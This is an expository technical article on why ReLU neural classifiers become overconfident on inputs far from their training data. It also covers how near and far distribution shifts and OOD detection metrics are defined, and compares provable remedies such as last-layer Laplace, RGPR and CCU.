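# Near and far out-of-distribution shifts, and the limits of fixes for asymptotic overconfidence

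## ReLU overconfidence and the kinds of distribution shift

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It learns to do this from labelled examples, and its users treat the probabilities as a measure of how much to trust each answer. In use, a classifier also receives inputs unlike its training examples, such as a new kind of object, a street in fog, or the output of a broken sensor. Researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), and call inputs from the same source as the training data in-distribution (ID). Ideally, a classifier would spread its probabilities over the classes when given an OOD input, but it often assigns most of the probability to one class.

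One cause of this overconfidence can be described exactly in mathematical terms. Most image classifiers of the 2010s used a simple artificial neuron called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such a network becomes almost certain of some class if an input moves far enough out in nearly any direction. Later methods remove this effect. For example, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds uncertainty that grows faster than the network's outputs. But inputs that far out can lie beyond any real photograph, and researchers disagree about how useful a guarantee for them is.

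### Logits, softmax and linear regions

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The confidence is the largest of the $K$ probabilities. With ten classes it can't fall below 0.1, its value when all classes tie (uniform confidence). With two classes it equals $1/(1+e^{-|g|})$, where $g$ is the gap between the two logits. A gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.95, and a gap of 9 gives 0.9999.

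A ReLU computes $\max(0,t)$, so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates layers of these units with affine maps, which are weighted sums plus constants. For any given input, some units are on (positive) and the rest are off. Across inputs with the same on/off pattern, each ReLU multiplies by a fixed 1 or 0, so the whole network, however deep, is a single affine map $f(x) = Vx + a$. Row $k$ of $V$ holds the slopes of logit $k$.

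The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a linear region. Each hidden unit contributes one flat boundary, so a region is an intersection of half-spaces, or a convex polytope. There are finitely many patterns and therefore finitely many regions, so some regions, called outer regions, must extend to infinity to cover the whole input space. The same description applies to networks with convolutional and residual layers, with average or max pooling, and with the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

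### The theorem and its proof

Let $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$ on region $l$, and suppose that no $V^l$ contains two identical rows. Then, as Hein and colleagues proved, for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$p_k(\alpha x) \geq 1 - \epsilon, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

"Almost every" leaves out a set of inputs with zero volume. The proof takes three steps.

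First, as $\alpha$ grows, the points $\alpha x$ eventually stay in a single outer region. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray can cross between them only finitely many times.

Second, one logit grows fastest in that region. Logit $k$ at the point $\alpha x$ equals $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where $s_k$ is the product of row $k$ with $x$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest slope $s_k$. Two slopes can tie only if $x$ is perpendicular to the difference between their rows. Because the rows differ, such inputs lie on hyperplanes, which have no volume.

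Third, softmax turns a growing lead into certainty. Dividing through by the leading term gives

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k^*} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{k^*}) + a_j - a_{k^*}}}.$$

Every $s_j - s_{k^*}$ is negative and the offsets $a_j$ stay fixed, so every exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability tends to 1.

The theorem does not assume that the network is trained, so it holds for random weights as well as for an accurate network. The winning class depends on the direction of $x$ in the outer region, which may be unrelated to what $x$ depicts. The condition on rows is also weak, since Hein and colleagues call a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and a violation exempts only the region where it occurs. The theorem does not specify how large the factor $\alpha$ must be before the confidence saturates. It could be 2 or a million,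 and finding out requires scaling inputs experimentally.

### A two-class example, and why temperature does not help

Suppose a network has one input number $z$, two hidden units $h_1 = \max(0, z)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, z-3)$, and two logits, $f_A = h_2$ and $f_B = h_1/2$. It has three linear regions, which are below 0, from 0 to 3, and above 3. Scaling up an input that starts at $z = 2$ eventually moves it from the second region into the third.

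| Factor $\alpha$ | Input $z$ | $f_A$ | $f_B$ | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | B | 0.73 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | tie | 0.50 |
| 6 | 12 | 9 | 6 | A | 0.95 |
| 12 | 24 | 21 | 12 | A | 0.9999 |

In the outer region above 3, logit A rises with slope 1 and logit B with slope 1/2, so the network eventually predicts A, although it predicts B at first. Its confidence dips before approaching 1. The exception is below zero, where both units are off, both logits are 0, and the confidence stays at 0.5 however far the input moves from zero. The two rows of $V$ are identical there, which the theorem's condition rules out.

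The usual remedy for overconfident probabilities is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought into wide use. It divides every logit by one positive number $T$. One picks $T$ by minimising the usual training loss on a fresh set of labelled data, and this never changes the order of the classes (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*).

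In the toy network, the gap between the logits above $z = 3$ becomes $(z/2 - 3)/T$. It reaches 9, which corresponds to 0.9999 confidence, at $z = 6 + 18T$, which is 24 for $T = 1$, 42 for $T = 2$ and 186 for $T = 10$. Raising the temperature moves this point further out, but confidence still approaches 1 for any fixed $T$, because the gap still grows linearly with $z$. The fitting procedure also doesn't favour a $T$ that lowers confidence far from the training data, because Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test data come from the training distribution.

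Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) reported consistent results in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs and then tested it on random-pixel images multiplied by 2,000. Temperature scaling lowered the network's average confidence on these images only from 98.7% to 98.4%, but lowered it from 97.1% to 95.4% on ordinary test photographs.

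### How far the result reaches

Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, consider inputs in which only some coordinates grow. Their classifier predicts the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. The scan stays within its normal range, but the date can be many years past the training data, which cover 2005 to 2008. This case matters because elapsed time, unlike pixel brightness, has no natural upper limit. To prove that the original theorem still applies, one can fold the fixed coordinates into the first layer's offsets, since they only add a constant there, and apply the theorem to the resulting smaller network. The smaller network must itself satisfy the theorem's condition on rows. If the logits ignored the date, for example, the condition would fail and the classifier would not become more confident as the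 date increased.

The other extension concerns activation functions. The theorem does not cover the GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3, then evaluated it far outside that range. The output grew on both sides, with slopes of about 5.5 and −5.9. A single GELU unit grows on only one side, but fitting the curve had produced some units that grow to the left and others that grow to the right. Across a range of widths, 14 of 15 such networks did the same. These were regression networks with one output, so the experiment shows that outputs grow but does not measure confidence. Still, the third step of the proof uses only steady growth at different rates.

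Kang and colleagues found a counterexample to this overconfidence, which Rocha and colleagues also discuss. As inputs become more unusual, networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards the constant prediction that would do best on average over the training data. They saw this on eight datasets, in both convolutional networks and transformers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns a limit and those datasets lie at finite distances. Whether the proof applies also depends on the architecture. Batch normalisation with frozen statistics is just another affine map at test time, so the proof still holds. Layer normalisation divides each input's features by their own spread, which keeps them bounded, so the second step of the proof fails.

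### Four kinds of unusual input

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Every image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. All valid images therefore lie in a bounded box and cannot be scaled to infinity, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, their theorem does not directly apply to images. People use "near" and "far" for at least four different situations around that box.

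The theorem is about scaled inputs, such as a photograph of a ship with every pixel value multiplied by 100. No camera produces such an image, and no screen can display it, because a pixel value of 1 already means full brightness. The Euclidean distance between two valid CIFAR-10 images is at most about 55 (the square root of 3,072), while multiplying a mid-grey photograph by 100 moves it about 2,700.

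A noise image looks nothing like a photograph, but it stays inside the box of allowed pixel values, so the theorem implies nothing about it. Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training photographs and half by drawing every pixel at random. They then blurred the images to give them some of the smoothness of real pictures, and stretched the contrast back to the full range.

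A far shift replaces the training photographs with clearly different natural images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the usual example is SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. A near shift changes the images much less. For example, a picture of a bottle or an apple from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes, matches the training photographs in size and style and also shows a single object, but the object belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A CIFAR-10 picture of a ship with light fog added is also a near shift.

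So a proof about behaviour "far from the data" and a benchmark score on "far-OOD" data cover different inputs. The proof concerns scaled inputs, while the benchmark usually contains images of house numbers, textures and landscapes, which all lie inside the box of valid pixel values.

### Semantic and covariate shift

The classifier should signal that the bottle belongs to no known class, but it should still label the foggy ship correctly. The bottle is a semantic shift, in which classes absent from training appear. The foggy ship is a covariate shift, in which the appearance of the inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the rule that links appearance to label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems (2025)* gives another example of covariate shift, a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

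By convention, OOD detection means detecting semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, counts a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise the dog, and *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same rule. Under this convention, a detector that flags every blurry photo is making mistakes, even if the blur has made the classifier less accurate.

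Papers combine the near/far distinction with the semantic/covariate distinction in different ways. The first version of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used "near" for datasets with only semantic shift and "far" for datasets that also have an obvious change of style. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also separates near from far within covariate shift, and treats the difference more as one of difficulty than of measurable distance. Scaled inputs don't fit neatly into either scheme. The ship at 100 times its brightness is formally a covariate shift because the object hasn't changed, but researchers who prove asymptotic guarantees want the classifier to fall back to uniform confidence there.

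### The four measures

Most tests of OOD behaviour give each input a score, often the model's confidence, and check whether ID inputs score higher than OOD inputs. The simplest summary is mean maximum confidence, the average confidence over a dataset, which should be high on ID data and low on OOD data.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means OOD inputs usually score higher. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

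Suppose we test a classifier on 20 ID images and five OOD images. Its confidence is 0.95 on 18 of the ID images, 0.70 on one and 0.40 on the other. Its confidence on the OOD images is 0.97, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. The number of ID images with higher confidence than each of these is 0, 18, 19, 19 and 20, respectively. The ID image therefore has the higher confidence in 76 of the 100 ID-OOD pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Accepting 95% of the ID images, or 19 of 20, requires a threshold of 0.70. Two of the five OOD images exceed this threshold, so FPR@95 is 40%. The mean maximum confidence is 0.91 on the ID images and 0.63 on the OOD images, even though an OOD image has the highest confidence.

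FPR@95 depends on which inputs are treated as positives. The definition above uses ID inputs, as do *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the small example, catching at least 95% of the five OOD images means catching all five, including the one at 0.97, and a threshold that does this also rejects every ID image. FPR@95 is therefore 100% under their convention and 40% under the definition above, while AUROC is 0.76 under both.

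The fourth measure, expected calibration error (ECE), concerns correct labels. If a classifier gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. To compute ECE, one sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the mismatch, with larger bins weighing more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in bin $m$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in it. Hoffmann and Klein, for example, use 15 bins. If 80 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 20 in a bin with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.70, then ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06. ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally. It suits covariate shift, where the model can still give a correct answer. On a new class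 every answer is wrong, so ECE equals the mean maximum confidence.

With two classes, dividing the logits by $T$ lowers every confidence but keeps all inputs in the same order, so temperature scaling cannot change AUROC, except through rounding when confidences saturate at 1. In their 2020 tests with two CIFAR-10 classes and noise scaled by 100, Kristiadi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.113 both with and without temperature scaling.

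The table below shows results for normally trained ten-class CIFAR-10 networks. The first four rows come from Hein and colleagues' 2018 experiments. The last row comes from the network that Kristiadi and colleagues tested in 2020, and they did not report FPR@95 for it.

| Test inputs | Kind | Mean maximum confidence | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | ID | 0.949 | – | – |
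| CIFAR-100 | near shift | 0.764 | 0.856 | 71.5% |
| SVHN | far shift | 0.800 | 0.850 | 78.3% |
| Smoothed noise | noise image | 0.825 | 0.827 | 81.8% |
| Random noise × 2,000 | scaled input | 0.987 | 0.109 | – |

Scaled noise stood out from the other shifts because the network was more confident on it than on real photographs in about 89% of pairs. Among the valid images, the network was slightly worse at distinguishing far shifts (house numbers and noise) from its training classes than at distinguishing a near shift (CIFAR-100 objects) from them. *COOkeD*, like most of the later literature, instead describes near shifts as harder to detect.

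## The case for guaranteed low confidence far from the data

The case for asymptotic guarantees comes mainly from Matthias Hein, Alexander Meinke, Agustinus Kristiadi and Philipp Hennig at the University of Tübingen. They argue that low confidence should bring in a backup sensor in a self-driving car or a doctor in a diagnostic system, and that this matters most on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hein and colleagues therefore call low confidence far from the training data "a minimal requirement for any classifier".

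Calling the requirement "minimal" means that a classifier should meet it, but that meeting it is not enough. For example, a classifier that gave all $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$ on every input would meet it and be useless.

ReLU networks don't guarantee low confidence far from the data, and adjusting their outputs afterwards doesn't help. With temperature scaling, confidence still approaches 1. A reject option, which withholds the answer when confidence is low, never triggers because confidence is high. Hein and colleagues concluded that preventing this seems to require a different architecture. Their own method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), trains a ReLU network to be uncertain on noise images and on the highest-confidence image it can find within 0.3 per pixel of each one. This doesn't change the architecture, so the theorem still applies, and Kristiadi and colleagues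 note that ACET does not work when inputs are scaled by large factors.

Testing also cannot show that a classifier meets the requirement, because the requirement covers every direction and every large distance, while a test covers a few thousand inputs. The Tübingen group therefore looks for proofs. In the two-class toy network of the previous section, confidence is 0.5, the ideal value, at $\alpha = 3$ but 0.9999 at $\alpha = 12$, so testing only at $\alpha = 3$ would have missed the overconfidence.

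### A classifier that meets the requirement

Radial basis function (RBF) networks, an older kind of classifier, show that the requirement is achievable. An RBF network computes each logit from the distances between the input $x$ and the $N$ training inputs $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

The weights $a_{kl}$ come from training, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the influence of a training input fades. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input. Let $A$ be the largest value, over all pairs of classes $j$ and $k$, of $\sum_l |a_{jl} - a_{kl}|$. Hein and colleagues proved that if

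$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right),$$

then every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$.

The proof bounds the differences between logits. Every training input is at least $r$ away, so each exponential is at most $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, and no two logits differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. The condition on $r$ makes this bound at most $\log(1 + K\epsilon)$. The probability of class $k$ is 1 divided by the sum of $e^{f_j - f_k}$ over all $K$ classes, and each term in that sum lies between $1/(1+K\epsilon)$ and $1+K\epsilon$. The probability is therefore at most $(1+K\epsilon)/K = 1/K + \epsilon$ and at least $1/(K(1+K\epsilon)) \ge 1/K - \epsilon$.

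With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, confidence is at most 0.11 once the nearest training input is 2.64 away. Making the weights 100 times larger increases this distance only to 3.40, because $A$ appears inside a logarithm in the bound. The logits of an RBF network approach zero far from the data, whereas those of a ReLU network keep growing.

The result applies only to RBF networks, and Hein and colleagues called a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem. Last-layer Laplace, RGPR and CCU are three responses that keep a ReLU network and add something to limit its confidence. Their theorems differ a good deal in strength.

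### Last-layer Laplace: a limit below 1

Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions from many plausible settings. The Laplace approximation produces such a distribution from a trained network with little extra computation. It centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its spread from the curvature of the training objective, so a weight that the data determine precisely gets a small variance. In *Being Bayesian*, Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a last-layer Laplace approximation (LLLA) is enough for two classes.

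All earlier layers then stay fixed and turn the input into features $\phi(x)$. The logit gap is $w^\top \phi(x)$, where the weights $w$ have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The gap is therefore itself Gaussian, with mean $m = \mu^\top \phi$ and variance $s^2 = \phi^\top \Sigma \phi$. Averaging the predicted probability over this Gaussian has no exact formula, but a standard shortcut, the probit approximation, gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$ with

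$$z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} s^2}}.$$

Uncertainty about the weights thus shrinks the gap. It never changes the gap's sign, so every prediction keeps its class.

Now scale the input. In an outer region the features are affine in $\alpha$, so both the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ grow linearly. For large $\alpha$ the 1 under the root stops mattering, and $\alpha$ cancels:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} |z(\alpha x)| = \frac{|\mu^\top u|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, u^\top \Sigma u}} \leq \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}$$

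Here $u$ is the direction in which the features grow, and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, which is the weights' smallest variance along any direction. The bound on the right is the same for every input. A companion theorem gives a similar bound for a Gaussian over the weights of all layers, after replacing the network with its linear approximation in those weights.

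So the confidence of a two-class network tends to a constant below 1. That constant can be almost anything, because it depends on the ratio of $s$ to $m$ far out:

| Standard deviation relative to mean, far out | Limiting confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 times the mean | 0.58 |
| equal to the mean | 0.83 |
| one fifth of the mean | 0.9997 |

A network in the last row satisfies the theorem, but its confidence is still practically 1. The theorem also holds even if the Gaussian isn't fitted to the data. Kristiadi and colleagues tried a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and confidence far from the data again settled below 1, though predictions close to the training data lost their structure.

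The constant depends on the prior variance, a setting for how widely the weights could have varied before training. Kristiadi and colleagues chose this variance by balancing the fit on validation images against uncertainty on images of uniform random pixels. They could not set it as high as possible, because raising it lowers confidence everywhere, including on real photographs. They also could not choose it by fit to validation data alone, because those data lie close to the training data.

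Their main far-away test used the same kind of noise, multiplied by 2,000. The table gives the 2020 results for networks with ten classes (100 for CIFAR-100). MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits. Each cell gives the average confidence on the scaled noise, followed by the AUROC for distinguishing test images from that noise. The all-layer column shows a Laplace approximation over the whole network, with a covariance simplified to make it feasible to compute.

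| Training data | Standard network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7%, 0.109 | 17.4%, 1.000 | 61.8%, 0.876 |
| SVHN | 98.7%, 0.119 | 27.5%, 0.996 | 62.4%, 0.940 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5%, 0.028 | 5.9%, 0.999 | 37.1%, 0.842 |
| MNIST | 100.0%, 0.001 | 99.9%, 0.096 | 55.6%, 0.973 |

On CIFAR-10, LLLA turned a detector that was nearly always wrong into one that was always right. Predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds with LLLA, compared with 1.2 for the standard network and 151 for the all-layer version. The theorem does not apply to these networks because they are multi-class. Kristiadi and colleagues found that extending the proof to more than two classes is not straightforward, so they offered the table as evidence that multi-class networks behave the same way.

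On MNIST, LLLA left confidence on scaled noise at 99.9%, and a real digit had higher confidence than the noise in only about one pair in ten. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalues of the covariance were too small, perhaps because of the architecture and training procedure. If so, the network behaves as in the last row of the table of limits. With only two MNIST classes and noise scaled by 100, LLLA lowered confidence from 100% to 67.5%. The theorem allows both outcomes, so each network still has to be tested to see which one it produces, although the proof was supposed to make such tests unnecessary.

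### RGPR: a limit of exactly 1/K

The Laplace result is weak because $m$ and $s$ grow at the same rate. If the variance $s^2$ grew faster than $\alpha^2$, the ratio $m/s$ would go to zero and the confidence would fall to uniform. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension*, Kristiadi and colleagues get this faster growth by adding infinitely many ReLU features.

Take a single input coordinate $x > 0$. Place $n$ ReLU features $\max(0, x - c_i)$ along the line, with their kinks $c_i$ evenly spaced from 0 to some large $c_{\max}$. Give each feature an independent random weight with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2 c_{\max}/n$, and add them up. Only features whose kink lies below $x$ are on, and each of these contributes its weight variance times $(x - c_i)^2$. As $n$ goes to infinity, the sum becomes an integral:

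$$\text{Var}(x) = \sigma^2 \int_0^x (x - c)^2 \, dc = \frac{\sigma^2 x^3}{3}$$

One feature's variance grows with the square of the distance. The total variance grows with the cube because the number of active features also grows in proportion to $x$. With finitely many features, no more turn on past the last kink, so the variance grows only quadratically from there, as in any finite Bayesian ReLU network.

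The sum is an example of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance function is known as the cubic spline kernel. A mirror-image set of features covers negative $x$. For an input with $N$ coordinates, Kristiadi and colleagues average over them, so that the variance is

$$k(x,x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{3N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i|^3.$$

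RGPR adds an independent random function of this kind to each logit of an already trained Bayesian ReLU network. Each function has mean zero, so the mean logits are unchanged. It also adds almost nothing near the origin, where the training data can be centred and scaled to lie. The added variance there is slightly larger than in the paper's lemma, which gives order $\delta^3$ when $\|x\|^2 \leq \delta$, with $\delta$ below 1. A single coordinate can then be as large as $\sqrt{\delta}$, which makes the variance of order $\delta^{1.5}$. This correction doesn't affect behaviour far from the origin.

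There, the average logits grow like $\alpha$ and the variance like $\alpha^3$. The multi-class form of the probit approximation divides each logit by roughly its standard deviation, so the adjusted logits shrink like $\alpha / \alpha^{3/2} = 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. As all $K$ of them go to zero, the softmax probability of each class approaches $1/K$. The theorem therefore holds for any number of classes and any nonzero starting input, assuming the probit approximation and a network linearised in its weights. It does not give a distance at which confidence becomes low, and confidence falls slowly towards $1/K$. If there are two classes and their adjusted logits differ by 1 at some point far out, confidence is 0.73 there, 0.62 at four times the distance and 0.52 at 100 times.

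The cleanest check of the cubic growth is a regression experiment, in which the models predict a number with an error bar of one standard deviation. Kristiadi and colleagues fitted the models to four small tabular datasets and fed them Gaussian noise multiplied by 2,000. For a last-layer Laplace network on the housing dataset, RGPR raised the average error bar on this noise from 823 to 2,504, but only from 0.405 to 0.407 on ordinary data.

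One of the models was a Gaussian process with no hidden layers, so only the kernel on the inputs could affect it. Its own error bars on the noise were between about 1 and 3. With $\sigma^2 = 0.001$, the variance formula predicts that RGPR will raise them to about 2,060, and the measured values were between 1,931 and 1,974.

### Why RGPR measured 30% and not 10%

The results of the matching test for classifiers look less clear. Kristiadi and colleagues applied RGPR to three other Bayesian networks and measured confidence on uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. The networks used three methods: Kronecker-factored Laplace, the all-layer method from the earlier table; SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through near its end; and deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of the network's features.

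| Base network | CIFAR-10, without RGPR | CIFAR-10, with RGPR | SVHN, without RGPR | SVHN, with RGPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 64.5% | 29.9% | 63.4% | 27.5% |
| SWAG | 63.5% | 29.3% | 50.2% | 27.5% |
| Deep kernel learning | 46.4% | 22.0% | 49.1% | 22.1% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so the theorem's limit is 10%. All of the results are at least twice that.

Most of the difference comes from how the test computed its averages. The theorem uses the probit formula, but the experiment drew 10 random samples of the logits and averaged their softmax outputs. Far from the data, the random part of each logit is so large that each output puts nearly all its probability on one random class. The highest probability in the average is then like the share of the most common face in 10 rolls of a ten-sided die. That share is 10% only if every face appears exactly once,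 and it averages 27.5%.

Two of the three networks had exactly this value on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 the same two were only about two percentage points above it, perhaps because the ordinary logits still had some influence at that distance. So sampling explains almost all of the residue, and the 29.9% is not evidence against the theorem. The deep kernel learning results are lower than 10 rolls would give, but they match the average for 20 rolls, 22.0%. Kristiadi and colleagues report using 10 samples in all cases, though they had used 20 for deep kernel learning in *Being Bayesian*.

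The same arithmetic applies to the Laplace results. LLLA used 100 samples, for which the die gives 15.1%, so its 17.4% on CIFAR-10 was close to the lowest value the test could produce. The all-layer version used 20 samples, and its 61.8% is far above the 22.0% that sampling explains, so that network was overconfident.

With 10 samples, RGPR's confidence never settles near 10%, however far the input is from the data. Getting the average down to 11% would take roughly 2,400 samples. This hardly matters for detection, because a confidence of 30% is still far below the confidence on most real photographs, but it matters to anyone who reads the probabilities literally.

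Another limitation of the classifier test is that it probably used the extended version of RGPR, which places kernels on the hidden layers as well as the inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues set every kernel scale $\sigma^2$ to $10^{-10}$. For uniform noise scaled by 2,000, the kernel on the inputs then adds a variance of only about 0.07 to each logit (a standard deviation of 0.26), which is far too little to lower confidence from 64.5% to 29.9%. If the test did use the extended version, it supports the general idea of cubic variance but reveals little about the version on inputs alone, for which the regression experiment is better evidence.

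### CCU: a bound with a distance, and a bound for whole regions

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, took a different route. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), leaves the ReLU network as overconfident as it likes and decides separately how much to rely on it. It models two densities: $q_{\text{in}}(x)$, for how common an input like $x$ is in the training distribution, and $q_{\text{out}}(x)$, for how common it is among all other images. For the second they used auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web. The predicted probability of class $k$ is a weighted average of the network's answer and the uniform answer:

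$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{net}}(k \mid x)\, q_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\, q_{\text{out}}(x)}{q_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, q_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of OOD to ID inputs, which they set to 1. The mixture doesn't change the order of the classes. It does cap the confidence, because even a network that is completely certain contributes at most 1. Writing $\rho$ for $q_{\text{in}}/(\lambda q_{\text{out}})$,

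$$p(k \mid x) \leq \frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1 + K\rho}{1 + \rho}.$$

With ten classes, the cap on confidence is 0.99 when $\rho = 100$, 0.55 when $\rho = 1$ and 0.109 when $\rho = 0.01$. To guarantee low confidence for CCU, it is therefore enough to prove that $\rho$ is small, whatever the ReLU network outputs.

This is why Meinke and Hein chose a simple density model. More powerful generative models can assign high density to inputs far from their training data, and nobody could bound their density there. CCU models each density as a mixture of 100 Gaussians and trains both mixtures together with the classifier. Each ID Gaussian has centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$, and each OOD Gaussian has centre $\nu$ and width $\theta$. Training forces every $\theta$ to be at least twice the largest $\sigma$. Far from all the centres, both densities are practically zero, but the ID density falls off faster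 because its Gaussians are narrower, so $\rho$ still goes to zero.

The distance theorem puts numbers on this. Let $x_*$ be the training input nearest to $z$. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ belong to the ID Gaussian nearest to $z$ in units of its width, and $\nu$ and $\theta$ to the OOD Gaussian that contributes most at $z$. Let $\Delta = \theta^2/\sigma^2 - 1$. Then every class probability at $z$ is at most $(1+\epsilon)/K$ if

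$$d(z, x_*) \geq d(x_*, \mu) + d(\mu, \nu)\left(\frac{2}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right) + \theta \sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta} \log\left(\frac{K-1}{\epsilon \lambda} \cdot \frac{\sum_k a_k}{b}\right)}.$$

Here $a_k$ are the heights of the ID Gaussians and $b$ is the height of the chosen OOD Gaussian. The first two terms account for the training data, the ID centres and the OOD centres being in different places. The third is the extra distance needed for the wider Gaussian to exceed the narrower ones by a large enough margin.

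The theorem as printed lacks the 2 under the last root, although the algebra in its proof produces one. This can make the computed distance too short. For example, consider a case with two classes, two dimensions and one Gaussian of each kind, with widths of 1 and 2 and both centred on a training input. For a target confidence of at most 0.55, the printed formula gives a distance of 2.22, where the confidence can still be 0.69. The corrected formula gives 3.14, where the confidence is at most 0.545. The omission does not affect the limit of $1/K$ at infinite distance.

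The other guarantee covers a ball, meaning all inputs within a radius $R$ of some point $x_0$. Inside it, no input can be more than $R$ closer to an ID centre than $x_0$ is, or more than $R$ further from an OOD centre. Let $D_k$ be the distance from $x_0$ to the $k$-th ID centre and $E_l$ the distance to the $l$-th OOD centre, and let $[t]_+$ stand for $t$ when it is positive and for 0 otherwise. Putting both worst cases into the density ratio gives

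$$\beta(R) = \frac{\sum_k a_k\, e^{-[D_k - R]_+^2 / 2\sigma_k^2}}{\sum_l b_l\, e^{-(E_l + R)^2 / 2\theta_l^2}},$$

and the confidence cap with $\rho = \beta(R)/\lambda$ then holds throughout the ball. Since $\beta$ increases with $R$, a simple numerical search finds the largest ball that keeps confidence below a chosen limit. The result is cautious, because no single input can be at its closest to one centre and its furthest from another unless they line up. In the two-dimensional example, the largest ball that this method certifies around a point at distance 6 has a radius of 1.4. The confidence actually stays below 0.55 out to a radius of 2.9.

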